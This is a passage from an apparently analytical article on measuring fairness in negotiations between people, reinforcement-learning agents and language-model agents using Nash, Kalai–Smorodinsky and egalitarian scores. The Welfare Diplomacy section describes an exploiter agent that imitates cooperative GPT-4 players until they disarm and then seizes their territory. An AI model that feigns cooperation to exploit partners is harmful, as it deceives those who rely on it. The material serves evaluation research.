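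Scale invariance failed again. In one treatment, each person's fallback was 30 hens, but one person's hens laid twice as many eggs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each person 75 hens, while equal gains would require 90 for the person with the less productive hens and 60 for the other. The most common agreement was 100 and 50, which gave both people the same total earnings. Across all treatments, people received about 16 fewer hens for each extra egg their hens laid. A tax had little effect on earnings when it left the usual agreement available, but it lowered the taxed person's earnings when it ruled that agreement out. Navarro and Veszteg take these results as support for independence and monotonicity, two axioms that a rule can satisfy together only if it gives up scale invariance.

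About 15 per cent of agreements also left someone with less than they would have had by walking away, which broke a rule that bargaining theorists take for granted. In five treatments, dividing earnings equally meant that the person with the better fallback received less than that fallback. About a third of agreements were equal when this loss was 17 per cent of the fallback, about a fifth when it was 44 per cent, and none when it was 62 per cent. An evaluator using the Nash score would have to reject some of the participants' agreements as invalid because one of the gains is negative.

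Navarro and Veszteg used two measures to compare six solutions with the agreements, and got different results from each. One of the six, "deal-me-out", divides earnings equally unless that would leave someone with less than the fallback. In that case, that person gets exactly the fallback and the other gets the rest.

| Solution | Average distance from agreements | Agreements that match it |
|---|---|---|
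| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43% |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 15.2 | 24% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 13% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 28% |
| Equal division of earnings | 20.6 | 46% |
| In proportion to fallbacks | 23.0 | 19% |

Equal division ranks first by frequency, since many pairs chose it exactly, but fifth by distance, because when fallbacks were very unequal, the pairs that rejected it ended up far from it. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions tie on distance, although agreements matched the Nash solution more than twice as often. The researchers repeated the experiment with 84 new volunteers, replacing hens and taxes with tokens and exchange rates. Deal-me-out again ranked first by distance, and it competed with equal division for first place by frequency.

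Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2023) had buyers and sellers bargain over the terms of trade and limited how much money some buyers had, because the Nash rule and Kalai's proportional rule then predict different terms. They first estimated the two sides' bargaining power as equal, which makes the proportional rule the same as the egalitarian solution, and they found strong evidence for the proportional rule. But people do give up equality when it would lower their combined payoff. In *Efficiency versus equality in bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2019) let pairs bargain over a short list of contracts. Pairs avoided an equal contract if another contract was better for both. Many also chose an unequal contract with a higher total over an equal and efficient one, and more did so when the unequal contract paid one person even more.

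The results of the same experiment conflict with independence, which the two earlier experiments supported. Pairs settled on the equal contract more often when it lay between two unequal contracts than when the list contained only one unequal contract. Galeotti and colleagues call this a compromise effect. Under independence, adding a second unequal contract should not have made pairs choose the equal one more often.

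### Whether human choices should settle the standard

These results are a good reason to include an egalitarian score whenever payoffs are sums of money that both sides can see. People have to live with the agreements that agents negotiate for them, and an evaluator who reports only the Nash share may approve deals that those people would resent. The experiments also show that scale invariance is a substantive assumption, because bargainers reject it when they can compare earnings.

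These experiments do not justify adopting the most popular division as the standard. The bargainers all had a stake in the result, so their agreements reflect impatience, stubbornness and fear of ending up with nothing as well as views about fairness. In 64 per cent of the failed negotiations that Navarro and Veszteg recorded, the person with the worse fallback refused to earn less than the partner, even when the offer was better than walking away. The refusal may have been a matter of principle or a show of strength, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the outcome alone. Nydegger and Owen themselves described their results as evidence about how the axioms describe behaviour.

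The bargaining solutions people use may also be partly learned. *Focal points and bargaining* (1993) describes an experiment in which researchers conditioned different groups of subjects to use four different bargaining solutions and then studied how stable the conditioning was. If a group's choices depend on which solution it learned first, they are evidence of a convention, which can be unfair.

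The biggest obstacle to applying the experiments with people to learned agents is that people favour equal earnings, which often have no counterpart for agents because their rewards lack a common unit. The experiments support making the egalitarian solution the main standard when the units are comparable, though they don't prove it correct. They don't help to choose between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky when the units aren't comparable.

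### Averaging over episodes, seats and environments

An evaluation usually covers many episodes. If the question concerns expected returns, the evaluator should average the payoffs and then compute the score; if it concerns realised returns, the evaluator should score each episode and then average the scores. Either way, failed negotiations have to stay in the data at their disagreement payoffs. Suppose two agents reach the Nash solution of the running example in 60 per cent of episodes and fail to agree in the rest. Scored on agreements alone, they get 100 per cent. With the failures included, their expected payoffs are (3, 2), which give 36 per cent of the best product, or 60 per cent after taking the root. Cosentino and colleagues report the deal rate as a separate outcome. The distances in the hens experiment exclude the roughly 14 per cent of pairs that reached no agreement.

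If the two seats in a game differ, each agent should play both, and the evaluator should report the results for each seating separately. Suppose the payoffs, listed by seat, are (7, 2) when agent P sits first and (4, 4) when agent Q does. Their average is (5.5, 3), with a Nash share of 99 per cent. But P gets 140 per cent of the Nash payoff in the first seat and 120 per cent in the second, while Q gets 80 per cent and 60 per cent. The average hides P's advantage in both seats. Dividing each payoff by the Nash payoff for that seat shows it, without requiring the two seats to have the same unit.

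Raw distances and products from different environments have different units, so only shares or normalised distances can be averaged. An arithmetic mean of shares is still sensitive to errors in the reference points. Suppose agent team A scores 90 and 50 per cent in two environments and team B scores 70 and 68. A's mean is 70 and B's is 69. If a better search then raises the estimate of the best attainable value in the first environment by a quarter, A's score there falls to 72 and B's to 56, so A's mean becomes 61 and B's 62. With a geometric mean, B leads by about 3 per cent both before and after the correction, because the reference value cancels when one team's mean is divided by the other's. However, a single score of zero reduces the geometric mean to zero, so the evaluator should also report the number of complete failures.

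The three solutions agree in symmetric games, so a benchmark made up mostly of such games will make the choice between them look unimportant. The evaluator should therefore report scores for symmetric and asymmetric environments separately. Averages can also hide favouritism when some outcomes favour one agent and some favour the other, so the evaluator should report the lowest score and how often each agent came out ahead.

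### A minimal report

A reader needs enough information to recompute the scores under another standard. The report should begin with the choices that determine the reference points:

- what the payoffs measure, whether their units are comparable, and whether they are expected or realised;
- the disagreement point, how the evaluator obtained it, and whether another plausible one changes the verdict;
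- which joint policies were admissible, and how the evaluator found the payoff set and the ideal payoffs;
- the main solution, with the reason for choosing it and a statement that the choice came before the results;
- the number of trained teams, seats and episodes, and the share of episodes without agreement.

The results for X and Y would then fit in a short table like the one below, with the random choice among the three corners as a baseline.

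| | X | Y | Random corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | (6, 2.4) | (4, 3.5) | (4.67, 3) |
| Efficiency | 96% | 92.5% | 92% |
| Nash share (root) | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky share | 84% | 70% | 82% |
| Egalitarian share | 60% | 88% | 75% |
| Agent favoured, by Nash | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent favoured, by Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent favoured, by egalitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With real agents, each score also needs an interval that reflects differences between training runs and uncertainty about the reference points. Given such intervals, the two-point gap between X and Y in the Nash product would rarely be distinguishable from zero, but the 28-point gap in the egalitarian share might be, if the agents' utilities are measured in comparable units.

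## What the scores show for negotiating agents

Bargaining solutions suit negotiation games because the rules usually define the possible agreements and the outcome if talks fail. International competitions between negotiating programs were already under way in 2011. By 2020, when Vente and colleagues surveyed the field, distance to the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution was a standard measure of fairness.

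Four later studies apply related scores to agents trained to negotiate by reinforcement learning or built on language models. The language models date from 2023 to 2025, so the results do not describe the strongest systems of late 2026. None of the four studies scores the same outcomes against more than one of the three solutions, and no newer study of learned agents appears to do so. In some cases, though, the published averages are enough to calculate a second score.

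### People and trained agents dividing items

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a pool of items, each knowing only their own values for them. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, and both get zero if they don't reach a deal within ten turns. For *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues recruited 346 people to play for ten cents a point. Of these, 217 played one another, and 129 played one game against each of five trained agents.

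The five agents learned without any human data. One trained on its own reward by playing against itself, and the other four combined learned policies with look-ahead search. The researchers picked all five from more than a hundred candidates based on their results against other agents. Of the four that used search, two were chosen because the agents' own payoffs were high ("competitive"), one for high joint payoffs ("cooperative") and one for small differences between the two sides' payoffs ("fair").

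| People's opponent | People's average | Opponent's average | Nash product | Smaller average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 6.93 | 6.93 | 48.0 | 6.93 |
| Fair agent | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.2 | 5.98 |
| Cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 | 41.4 | 6.17 |
| Self-play agent | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.1 | 5.86 |
| Competitive agent 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 33.1 | 5.54 |
| Competitive agent 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.1 | 5.14 |

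The fair agent has the highest Nash product of the five, at 92 per cent of the figure for two people (6.93 squared). Li and colleagues conclude that a person and this agent together earn about as much as two people do.

The last column scores each outcome by the smaller of the two payoffs. This measure fits both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, which coincide here because both players value the whole pool at 10 and have a fallback of zero, so their greatest possible gains are equal. The cooperative agent scores slightly higher than the fair one. The confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the two, but the fair agent no longer has the lead it had under Nash.

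The fair agent's games with people also had the largest difference between the two sides, 1.41 points in the people's favour. Its label came from games against other trained agents. The smallest difference, 0.35 points, was in competitive agent 1's games, where both sides got less than in games with the fair or cooperative agent. A small difference in payoffs is therefore poor evidence of a good agreement unless the evaluator also checks for waste.

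The published Nash products are very close to the products of the two sides' averages, so they measure expected payoffs and cannot show inequality within single games. When two people play, or two copies of one agent, random seating gives both sides the same average. The Nash product is then the square of that average, so it depends only on the total. Two people who always divided the points 10 to 3.86, with chance deciding who got more, would also score 48.0.

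The comparison with people also depends on leaving out games that reached the 120-second limit, which were 15.2 per cent of the games against agents and 6.3 per cent of those between people. If these games counted as zero, and all five agents had timed out equally often, the fair agent's product would fall to about 32 and the people's to about 42, so the fair agent would reach 75 per cent of the people's product instead of 92 per cent. This adjustment may be too harsh on the agents, because the researchers made them wait about ten seconds before each move to resemble people, which used up much of the time.

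These figures don't include the best attainable product, so they don't show how close 44.2 is to the maximum. An evaluator could calculate that maximum by listing the possible divisions for each of the 6,796 pools in the game's database. The calculation would assume that the players know each other's values, so some of the shortfall would come from missing information rather than poor bargaining.

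### Splitting the gains from a used car

When two parties bargain only over price, every dollar one side gives up goes to the other, so no deal between their limits wastes anything. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) built an agent that bargains this way over a used car it is selling and tries to divide the gains equally. The seller cannot accept less than $12,500, the buyer cannot pay more than $13,500, and neither knows the other's limit. A deal creates $1,000 to divide.

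Shea and Yu aim for the egalitarian solution, a price of $13,000. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same price because each dollar of price changes each side's payoff by a dollar and their fallback payoffs are equal. The agent assumes that each side would walk away from a gain of less than $100, but this leaves the midpoint at $13,000.

At each turn, the agent uses the offers so far to estimate the range of prices still possible and finds the midpoint of that range. GPT-3.5 generates five candidate offers. A tree search, guided by a network trained to rate positions, then explores where they might lead, and the agent makes the offer with the best rating.

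The score is the difference between the two payoffs divided by the $1,000. It is 0 at the midpoint and 1 when one side gets everything (Shea and Yu print it with a minus sign). Subtracting it from 1 gives the egalitarian share, which is the smaller payoff divided by its maximum of $500.

| Seller | Buyer | Average price | Average payoff gap | Average egalitarian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | $12,644 | 0.88 | 12% |
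| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | $12,968 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Trained agent | GPT-4 | $13,062 | 0.12 | 88% |
| GPT-4 | people | $12,702 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Trained agent | people | $13,032 | 0.30 | 70% |

Each row with a GPT-4 buyer covers 100 simulated negotiations, and each row with human buyers covers 30 conversations. The trained agent has a clearly smaller gap with both kinds of buyer. It also beat sellers that had learned from human bargaining data, whose average gaps were 0.59 and 0.68.

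When the buyer was GPT-4, the GPT-4 seller was slightly fairer than the trained agent on expected payoffs but much less fair on realised ones. Its average price was $32 from the midpoint, compared with $62 for the trained agent. But its individual deals missed the midpoint by $285 on average, some in each direction, while more than half of the trained agent's deals were exactly at the midpoint. Realised payoffs matter more here because each sale involves a different buyer.

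With the GPT-4 buyer, nearly every unequal deal favoured the trained agent. Its prices averaged $62 above the midpoint, and their average distance from the midpoint, regardless of direction, was about $60. Apart from rounding, these two figures can match only if almost no deal fell below the midpoint.

The training reward explains this. The agent's reward is the smaller of the two gains, made negative if the agent got less than half. A price of $13,100 earns it 400 and a price of $12,900 earns it −400, although the two are equally far from an equal split.

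GPT-4 had the opposite bias with human buyers. Nearly all its unequal deals favoured the person, and buyers kept $798 of the $1,000 on average, compared with $468, close to an even split, when they faced the trained agent. Shea and Yu's participants rated the two similarly as negotiators, giving the trained agent an average of 4.10 out of 5 and GPT-4 3.97, a difference well within chance for 30 ratings each.

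A defect of the payoff gap is that it gives failed talks a perfect score of zero, because neither side gains anything. Shea and Yu discarded conversations in which a person walked away from a profitable deal, and all of these conversations were with GPT-4. Counting them would have improved GPT-4's payoff gap but lowered its egalitarian share.

The gap also doesn't show which deals left someone with a loss. If every gap were between 0 and 1, an average of 0.88 would limit the standard deviation to about 0.33. GPT-3.5's standard deviation was 0.49, so in some deals one side must have traded beyond its limit.

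The result also depends on the assigned limits. In one conversation, a buyer mentioned another car at $12,750 and then agreed to pay $13,000. Under the assigned limits, the deal counts as perfectly fair. But if the other car was real and just as good, the buyer's limit was really $12,750, which puts the midpoint at $12,625, and the buyer should have walked away.

Shea and Yu also prove that, in a negotiation of known length, their method can always reach a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that neither side can improve for itself by changing only its own behaviour. A Nash equilibrium differs from the Nash solution and has little to do with fairness. Any price that divides the whole surplus is an equilibrium, and the method reaches one by giving away nearly everything on its last turn if necessary. The evidence for equal division comes from the experiment, which covers one car and one pair of limits.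 The agent, unlike the GPT models, was trained for the quality that the score measures.

### A car contract with ten terms

Cosentino and colleagues had two language-model agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each agent's payoff is a weighted sum over the terms, with weights drawn at random and known only to that agent. Payoffs run from 0 at the agent's worst feasible contract to 1 at its ideal. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

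The main experiment tested whether an agent benefits from knowing what the other side wants. An informed agent saw a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, and the averages cover only those that ended in a deal. The product in this table is the buyer's average multiplied by the seller's.

| Who is informed (Qwen3) | Buyer | Seller | Sum | Product | No deal |
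|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 0.290 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 0.293 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 0.289 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 0.305 | 14% |

Joint welfare, the sum of the two payoffs, rises from 1.096 to 1.148 when both agents are informed. The buyer's average rises by 0.080, about four times the standard error, and the seller's falls by 0.028, which could easily be chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the sum rises from 1.051 to 1.120, and both sides gain, the buyer by 0.041 and the seller by 0.029.

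Informing only the seller helped the buyer, by 0.069 with Qwen3 and 0.070 with DeepSeek-R1, and lowered the seller's average with both models. A seller that used the information well would have kept most of the benefit.

Whether information made the Qwen3 agreements better overall depends on the standard. The sum and the product both rise by about 5 per cent between the first row and the last, but the smaller payoff falls by 6 per cent. Because these payoffs are fractions of each agent's ideal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximises the smaller one. These comparisons are rough, since multiplying averages is not the same as averaging the products of individual deals.

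When only the seller is informed, the buyer's apparent gain disappears if failed negotiations count as zero, because fewer talks succeed. The buyer's expected payoff is then 0.561 and the seller's 0.314, compared with 0.566 and 0.388 when neither is informed. The higher failure rate may be due to chance, since DeepSeek-R1 showed no such increase, and Qwen3's failure rate with neither side informed was 13 per cent in this experiment but only 5 per cent in the next.

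The next experiment measured distance to the Nash solution and to the Pareto frontier. Cosentino and colleagues report these distances for negotiations where neither agent was informed and where both were, but not where only one was. In half of the negotiations, a template required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would concede and what they wanted in return.

| Informed | Template | Qwen3: Nash | Qwen3: frontier | Qwen3: no deal | DeepSeek-R1: Nash | DeepSeek-R1: frontier | DeepSeek-R1: no deal |
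|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | 0.240 | 0.084 | 5% | 0.233 | 0.109 | 8% |
| Neither | yes | 0.255 | 0.095 | 5% | 0.239 | 0.120 | 7% |
| Both | no | 0.228 | 0.053 | 13% | 0.221 | 0.074 | 11% |
| Both | yes | 0.207 | 0.058 | 20% | 0.195 | 0.066 | 13% |

Moving 0.17 from one agent to the other, starting at the Nash solution, gives a distance of 0.24. Without the template, informed agents wasted less with both models, reaching agreements closer to the frontier by more than three standard errors. The distance to the Nash solution fell by only 0.012, less than one standard error, so their division of the gains was not measurably closer to Nash.

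For informed Qwen3 agents, the template reduced the distance to the Nash solution from 0.228 to 0.207 but raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 per cent. With failures counted as zero, the buyer's expected payoff fell from 0.631 to 0.557 and the seller's from 0.383 to 0.370, so judging by distance alone would favour the condition that was worse for both agents.

### The worst contract as a baseline

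These distances measure each agent's gains from the worst contract it could sign, so the solution depends on which contracts the agents are allowed to sign. For example, in a negotiation over price alone, the buyer may pay between $20,000 and $45,000, and the seller may accept between $25,000 and $55,000. The buyer's worst price is $45,000 and the seller's is $25,000, so the Nash solution is the midpoint, $35,000. If the designer raised the buyer's ceiling to $55,000, the solution would move to $40,000, although neither agent's preferences had changed.

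A real alternative would move the midpoint in the other direction. If the buyer could get the same car elsewhere for $30,000, the midpoint would be $27,500. A deal at $35,000 matches the study's reference point exactly, but this buyer would save $5,000 by buying elsewhere.

With ten terms, the worst contract combines a bad price with late delivery, the wrong model, the wrong colour and so on. Almost any agreement is better than that, so requiring both agents to gain excludes very little. Using the worst contract as the disagreement point also treats every failed negotiation as a loss to both sides, although a real buyer is sometimes right to leave without a deal.

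The baseline does allow a simple check on how the gains were divided. If each agent's ideal contract is acceptable to the other and lotteries are allowed, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions guarantee each agent at least half of its greatest possible gain, or 0.5 here. The seller averaged between 0.40 and 0.47 in every condition with Qwen3, which suggests that it got less than either solution would give it.

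The check is only suggestive because the permitted ranges do not fully overlap. The seller's ideal price may be $55,000, which the buyer is not allowed to pay. If so, the seller cannot reach the top of its payoff scale, and a payoff of 0.45 is closer to its best achievable result than it appears. An evaluator should calculate ideal payoffs only from contracts that both agents can sign, and repeat the analysis with at least one fallback based on a plausible outside offer.

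### Different bargaining behind similar scores

The sellers might have done badly because they misread the buyers, bargained poorly or chose to be generous. The payoffs alone do not show which, so Cosentino and colleagues examined the agents' written reasoning and how their offers changed from turn to turn.

By the middle of a negotiation, about 70 per cent or more of what informed agents had written about the other side's priorities was correct, so misreading is not the main cause. Sellers moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, but usually without gaining on the terms they valued most. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a higher price in return, as the average difference was less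 than $1,000.

The final price depended strongly on the first price that either agent proposed and only weakly on how much each cared about price. A pair could therefore come close to the Nash solution only because the first offer happened to be near it. To test this, an evaluator could rerun the same negotiations with different opening prices. If the final price shifts with the opening price, closeness to the Nash solution in the original runs is weak evidence that the agents can find a fair division.

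The two models also reached similar scores while negotiating differently. Buyers based on Qwen3 tended to resist what they believed the seller wanted, while buyers based on DeepSeek-R1 tended to accommodate it. Yet when neither side was informed, the average distances to the Nash solution were 0.240 and 0.233. This difference in behavior would matter to someone choosing an agent to buy a car, since a seller who noticed the accommodating habit could take advantage of it.

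### Nash welfare in a seven-player game

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) scored language models in a modified version of the board game Diplomacy. In the standard game, seven European powers negotiate in private and fight over supply centres until one of them controls 18. One player's success is another's failure, so measuring total welfare is useless. In the modified game, each player earns points every winter equal to the centres it holds minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, ten in most experiments, and each player tries to maximise its own points. All seven can do well if they divide the neutral centres and disband their armies, but a disarmed country is easy to invade.

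Nash welfare is the product of the players' gains. In the experiments the researchers set every disagreement payoff to zero and report the seventh root,

(u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7),

where uᵢ is player i's points divided by the number of years. The usual board has 34 supply centres, so the seven payoffs cannot add up to more than 34, and the root cannot exceed 34/7, or about 4.86. It is sensitive to the weakest player. If six players get 5 and one gets 0.1, the average payoff is 4.3 but the root is 2.9, and if any player ends with no points at all, the score is zero.

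The zero baseline resembles the worst contract in the car study. Players have to remove units they cannot support, so nobody's points can go below zero, but a country would not necessarily get zero if cooperation broke down. For example, two outcomes might differ only in the points they give two of the players, with (6, 4) in one and (5, 5) in the other. With a baseline of zero, the products are 24 and 25, so the equal outcome scores higher. If the first player could secure 2 points a year without cooperating, the products would be 16 and 15, and the unequal outcome would score higher.

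Mukobi and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2, Llama 2 70B and an earlier version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to act as an assistant. In each game, the same model played all seven countries. It received the rules, the state of the board and recent messages, then wrote its reasoning, orders and messages to the other countries. The researchers ran five games per model and compared the results with two baselines, players who choose moves at random and a fixed plan that divides the neutral centres and disarms everyone after the first year. They treat the plan's result as an upper limit on Nash welfare.

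GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than random play. The paper's abstract describes the agents as attaining high welfare, which fits those two much better than the rest. Without the random baseline, a reader could have mistaken a middling score for evidence of cooperation. The weaker models sometimes failed to write legal orders, so a low score does not prove selfishness.

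A group's Nash score also does not show how much each player got. Mukobi and colleagues analyse a small version of the game in which two of seven players border the same neutral centre. In one equilibrium the first of these neighbours takes the centre, and in another the second does. In both, six players earn 2 points a year and one earns 1, so the product of their points is 64, but the two neighbours prefer different equilibria. A coin toss between the equilibria would give each neighbour an expected 1.5 points a year and raise the product to 72. The published scores do not show whether the language models found such compromises or whether some countries always did better than others.

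High welfare was also vulnerable to an exploiter designed to start out playing like the other GPT-4 agents. Once the others have disarmed to ten units or fewer, or after three years, it switches to a policy trained on standard Diplomacy by reinforcement learning and begins to take their centres. When it has enough centres or the game is nearly over, it goes back to playing like the GPT-4 agent, disbands its own units and collects points.

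Mukobi and colleagues measured how many more points a year a player earned by exploiting the others than by playing as they did. A single exploiter earned more. The other agents kept disarming while a neighbour was openly attacking, and kept describing the attacker's motives as peaceful. With two exploiters, the measured advantage was smaller because they shared what they captured and the measure uses the score of the less successful one. These estimates are less certain than the welfare scores because each set of exploiters played only one game.

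## What the scores show when agents meet unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can settle on a convention during training, so a fair outcome between them doesn't show what either would do with an unfamiliar partner. Researchers therefore compare self-play, where agents meet the partners they trained with, to cross-play, where they meet partners from a separate training run. An evaluator can apply the three bargaining solutions to both, but the main benchmarks for new partners use measures that leave out most of the information about how the agents divide the gains.

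### How benchmarks score new partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a set of tests that place trained agents with unfamiliar partners in an environment they know from training, without letting them retrain. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 environments and 250 tests, and added games in which players have different roles.

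The main score is the average return of the tested agents, so two tested agents that earn 4 and 1 get the same score as two that earn 2.5 each. The returns of the unfamiliar agents don't count. Agapiou and colleagues suggest two secondary measures, the average return of the unfamiliar agents and the inequality among them. The average can reveal harm to the unfamiliar agents, but the inequality measure doesn't cover inequality between them and the tested agents.

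To compare tests, they rescale each score so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", which trains on the test itself to maximise its own return. The rescaled scores can be misleading. In a game called Coins, the random agent did so badly that every other agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate.

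One test uses Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which berries of a given colour ripen faster when more plants have that colour. Each player gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Four tested agents that prefer red join twelve agents that plant green, and Agapiou and colleagues write that the tested agents "must acquiesce" to the green convention. A high score means that the tested agents adapted well, but it doesn't measure whether a convention that gives them half as much reward per berry is fair.

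Research on zero-shot coordination, or cooperating with a new partner without joint training, relies on cross-play. Much of this research uses games in which all agents receive the same reward, so there is nothing to divide and the average return is a complete score. In a game with conflicting interests, the average return doesn't show which agents gained.

### An agent that copies its partner

In the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, an agent can always repeat its partner's previous choice. If the partner always chooses B or always chooses S, this agent coordinates in every round after the first, but the partner decides how the payoffs are divided. Two such agents that start with different choices would swap them forever and earn nothing.

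| Outcome | Payoffs | Nash share | Kalai–Smorodinsky share | Egalitarian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner always chooses B | (4, 1) | 89% | 67% | 50% |
| Partner always chooses S | (2, 2) | 89% | 67% | 100% |
| Shared fair coin | (3, 1.5) | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shares are the same for both conventions, because B and S mirror each other after rescaling. An evaluator can tell them apart by comparing each agent's payoff with its payoff from the fair coin. Under B, the first agent gets 133 per cent of that amount and the second gets 67 per cent, and these figures are reversed under S.

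The Melting Pot scale doesn't show the difference either. In the second seat, the copier earns 1 per round with a B partner and 2 with an S partner. No exploiter could earn more with either partner, and a random agent would earn half as much, so apart from the first round the copier scores a perfect 1 in both tests. The scale measures how well an agent does given its partner's behaviour, and here that behaviour already determines how the payoff is divided.

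### Separately trained agents in four games

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms that produce cooperation in self-play also do so in cross-play. Two of their games each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither agent defects. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent each earn 1 for any coin they pick up but lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour, so they cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

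The other two games, the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and a new version of the Coin Game, have several ways to cooperate, and the agents prefer different ones. The new Coin Game has two kinds of coin. Both agents must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always collecting Cooperation coins gives the highest total reward but benefits one agent more. Under a standard that penalises inequality, the agent that benefits less can sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

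The researchers used two learning algorithms. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adjusts each agent's policy to increase its own return, while accounting for how the change will affect the partner's next learning step. LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains a pair of policies to maximise a chosen welfare function, and also trains a punishment policy that the agent uses for a while if its partner departs from the cooperative policy. The welfare function was total payoff for some agents, and total payoff minus a penalty for unequal running rewards for others.

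In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents generally cooperated in both self-play and cross-play. In the other two games, cross-play scores fell slightly when agents had trained on the same welfare function and sharply when they had trained on different ones. An earlier draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives average payoffs from 40 training runs for Bach or Stravinsky. The last three columns below show the results of applying the share formulas to those averages.

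| Pair | Payoffs | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, self-play | (2.69, 1.34) | 80% | 89% | 67% |
| LOLA, cross-play | (1.30, 0.70) | 20% | 43% | 35% |
| Tit-for-tat, both on total payoff, cross-play | (3.87, 0.97) | 83% | 65% | 49% |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalising inequality, cross-play | (2.00, 2.00) | 89% | 67% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each, cross-play | (0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

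With LOLA, both agents lose about half their payoff in cross-play, so the scores fall much more because of waste than because the payoff is divided differently. Scaled up to the Pareto frontier, the self-play average is (3.01, 1.50), which almost exactly matches the fair coin's payoffs. But the individual runs cluster around always B, always S and alternating between them. Much of the apparent fairness comes from averaging pairs that favour different agents, and a user who deployed one of these pairs might get B every time.

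The tit-for-tat agents with different welfare functions earn nothing because one insists on B and the other on S. The researchers discarded agents that trained on total payoff but learned S instead of B. Keeping them would probably have lowered cross-play scores even among agents with the same welfare function. In the new Coin Game, almost all LOLA agents learned roughly the same egalitarian behaviour, so the pairs labelled as having different standards hardly differed and lost little when they played each other.

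### Flexible agents and the partners that exploit them

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of welfare functions instead of one. Each agent starts with one function from its set and draws again at random from the set if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that it cannot explain as a different standard of fairness. The table shows normalised cross-play scores in the new Coin Game, with one seat in the rows and the other in the columns. Each score uses whichever of the two welfare functions gives the outcome the higher score.

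| | Total payoff | Inequality penalty | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality penalty** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

For the worst pair, making one agent flexible raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the other flexible instead raises it to 0.91. Exchanging the two agents' welfare functions raises it to 0.92. A plausible explanation is that the pair fails only when each agent insists on the standard that favours itself. The agent that gains less from Cooperation coins then takes Disagreement coins, and its partner treats this as defection and punishes it. If each agent has the standard that favours the other, neither demands anything the other rejects.

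The drawback of flexibility is clearest in Bach or Stravinsky. In a protocol from the draft by Stastny and colleagues, each agent announces the welfare functions it will accept, and a random draw picks one that both named. If they have none in common, each uses its own default and the two mismatch.

| | Second accepts only B | Second accepts only S | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First accepts only B** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
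| **First accepts only S** | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| **First accepts either** | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

Two flexible agents reach the fair coin, but either could do better by insisting on its preferred outcome. The first would get 4 instead of 3 by accepting only B, and the second would get 2 instead of 1.5 by accepting only S. If both insist, they get nothing. A bargaining score may not show this exploitation. When the second agent insists on S, the Nash share falls only from 100 to 89 per cent, and the egalitarian share rises from 75 to 100 per cent.

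Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well agents with incompatible standards can do if neither policy is exploitable. Suppose B and S are both equilibria, and the first agent plays its part of B while the second plays its part of S. The first agent can't earn more than 2, its payoff in S, because it would then gain by abandoning its part of S, and S would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the second agent can't earn more than 1. Their payoffs therefore can't exceed (2, 1), which gives a Nash product 44 per cent as large as the best one.

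Agents can easily do worse than this limit. Suppose each agent responds to a deviation by permanently holding its partner to the lowest payoff it can. The first does this by always choosing B and the second by always choosing S, so their choices never match.

### Who benefits from a convention

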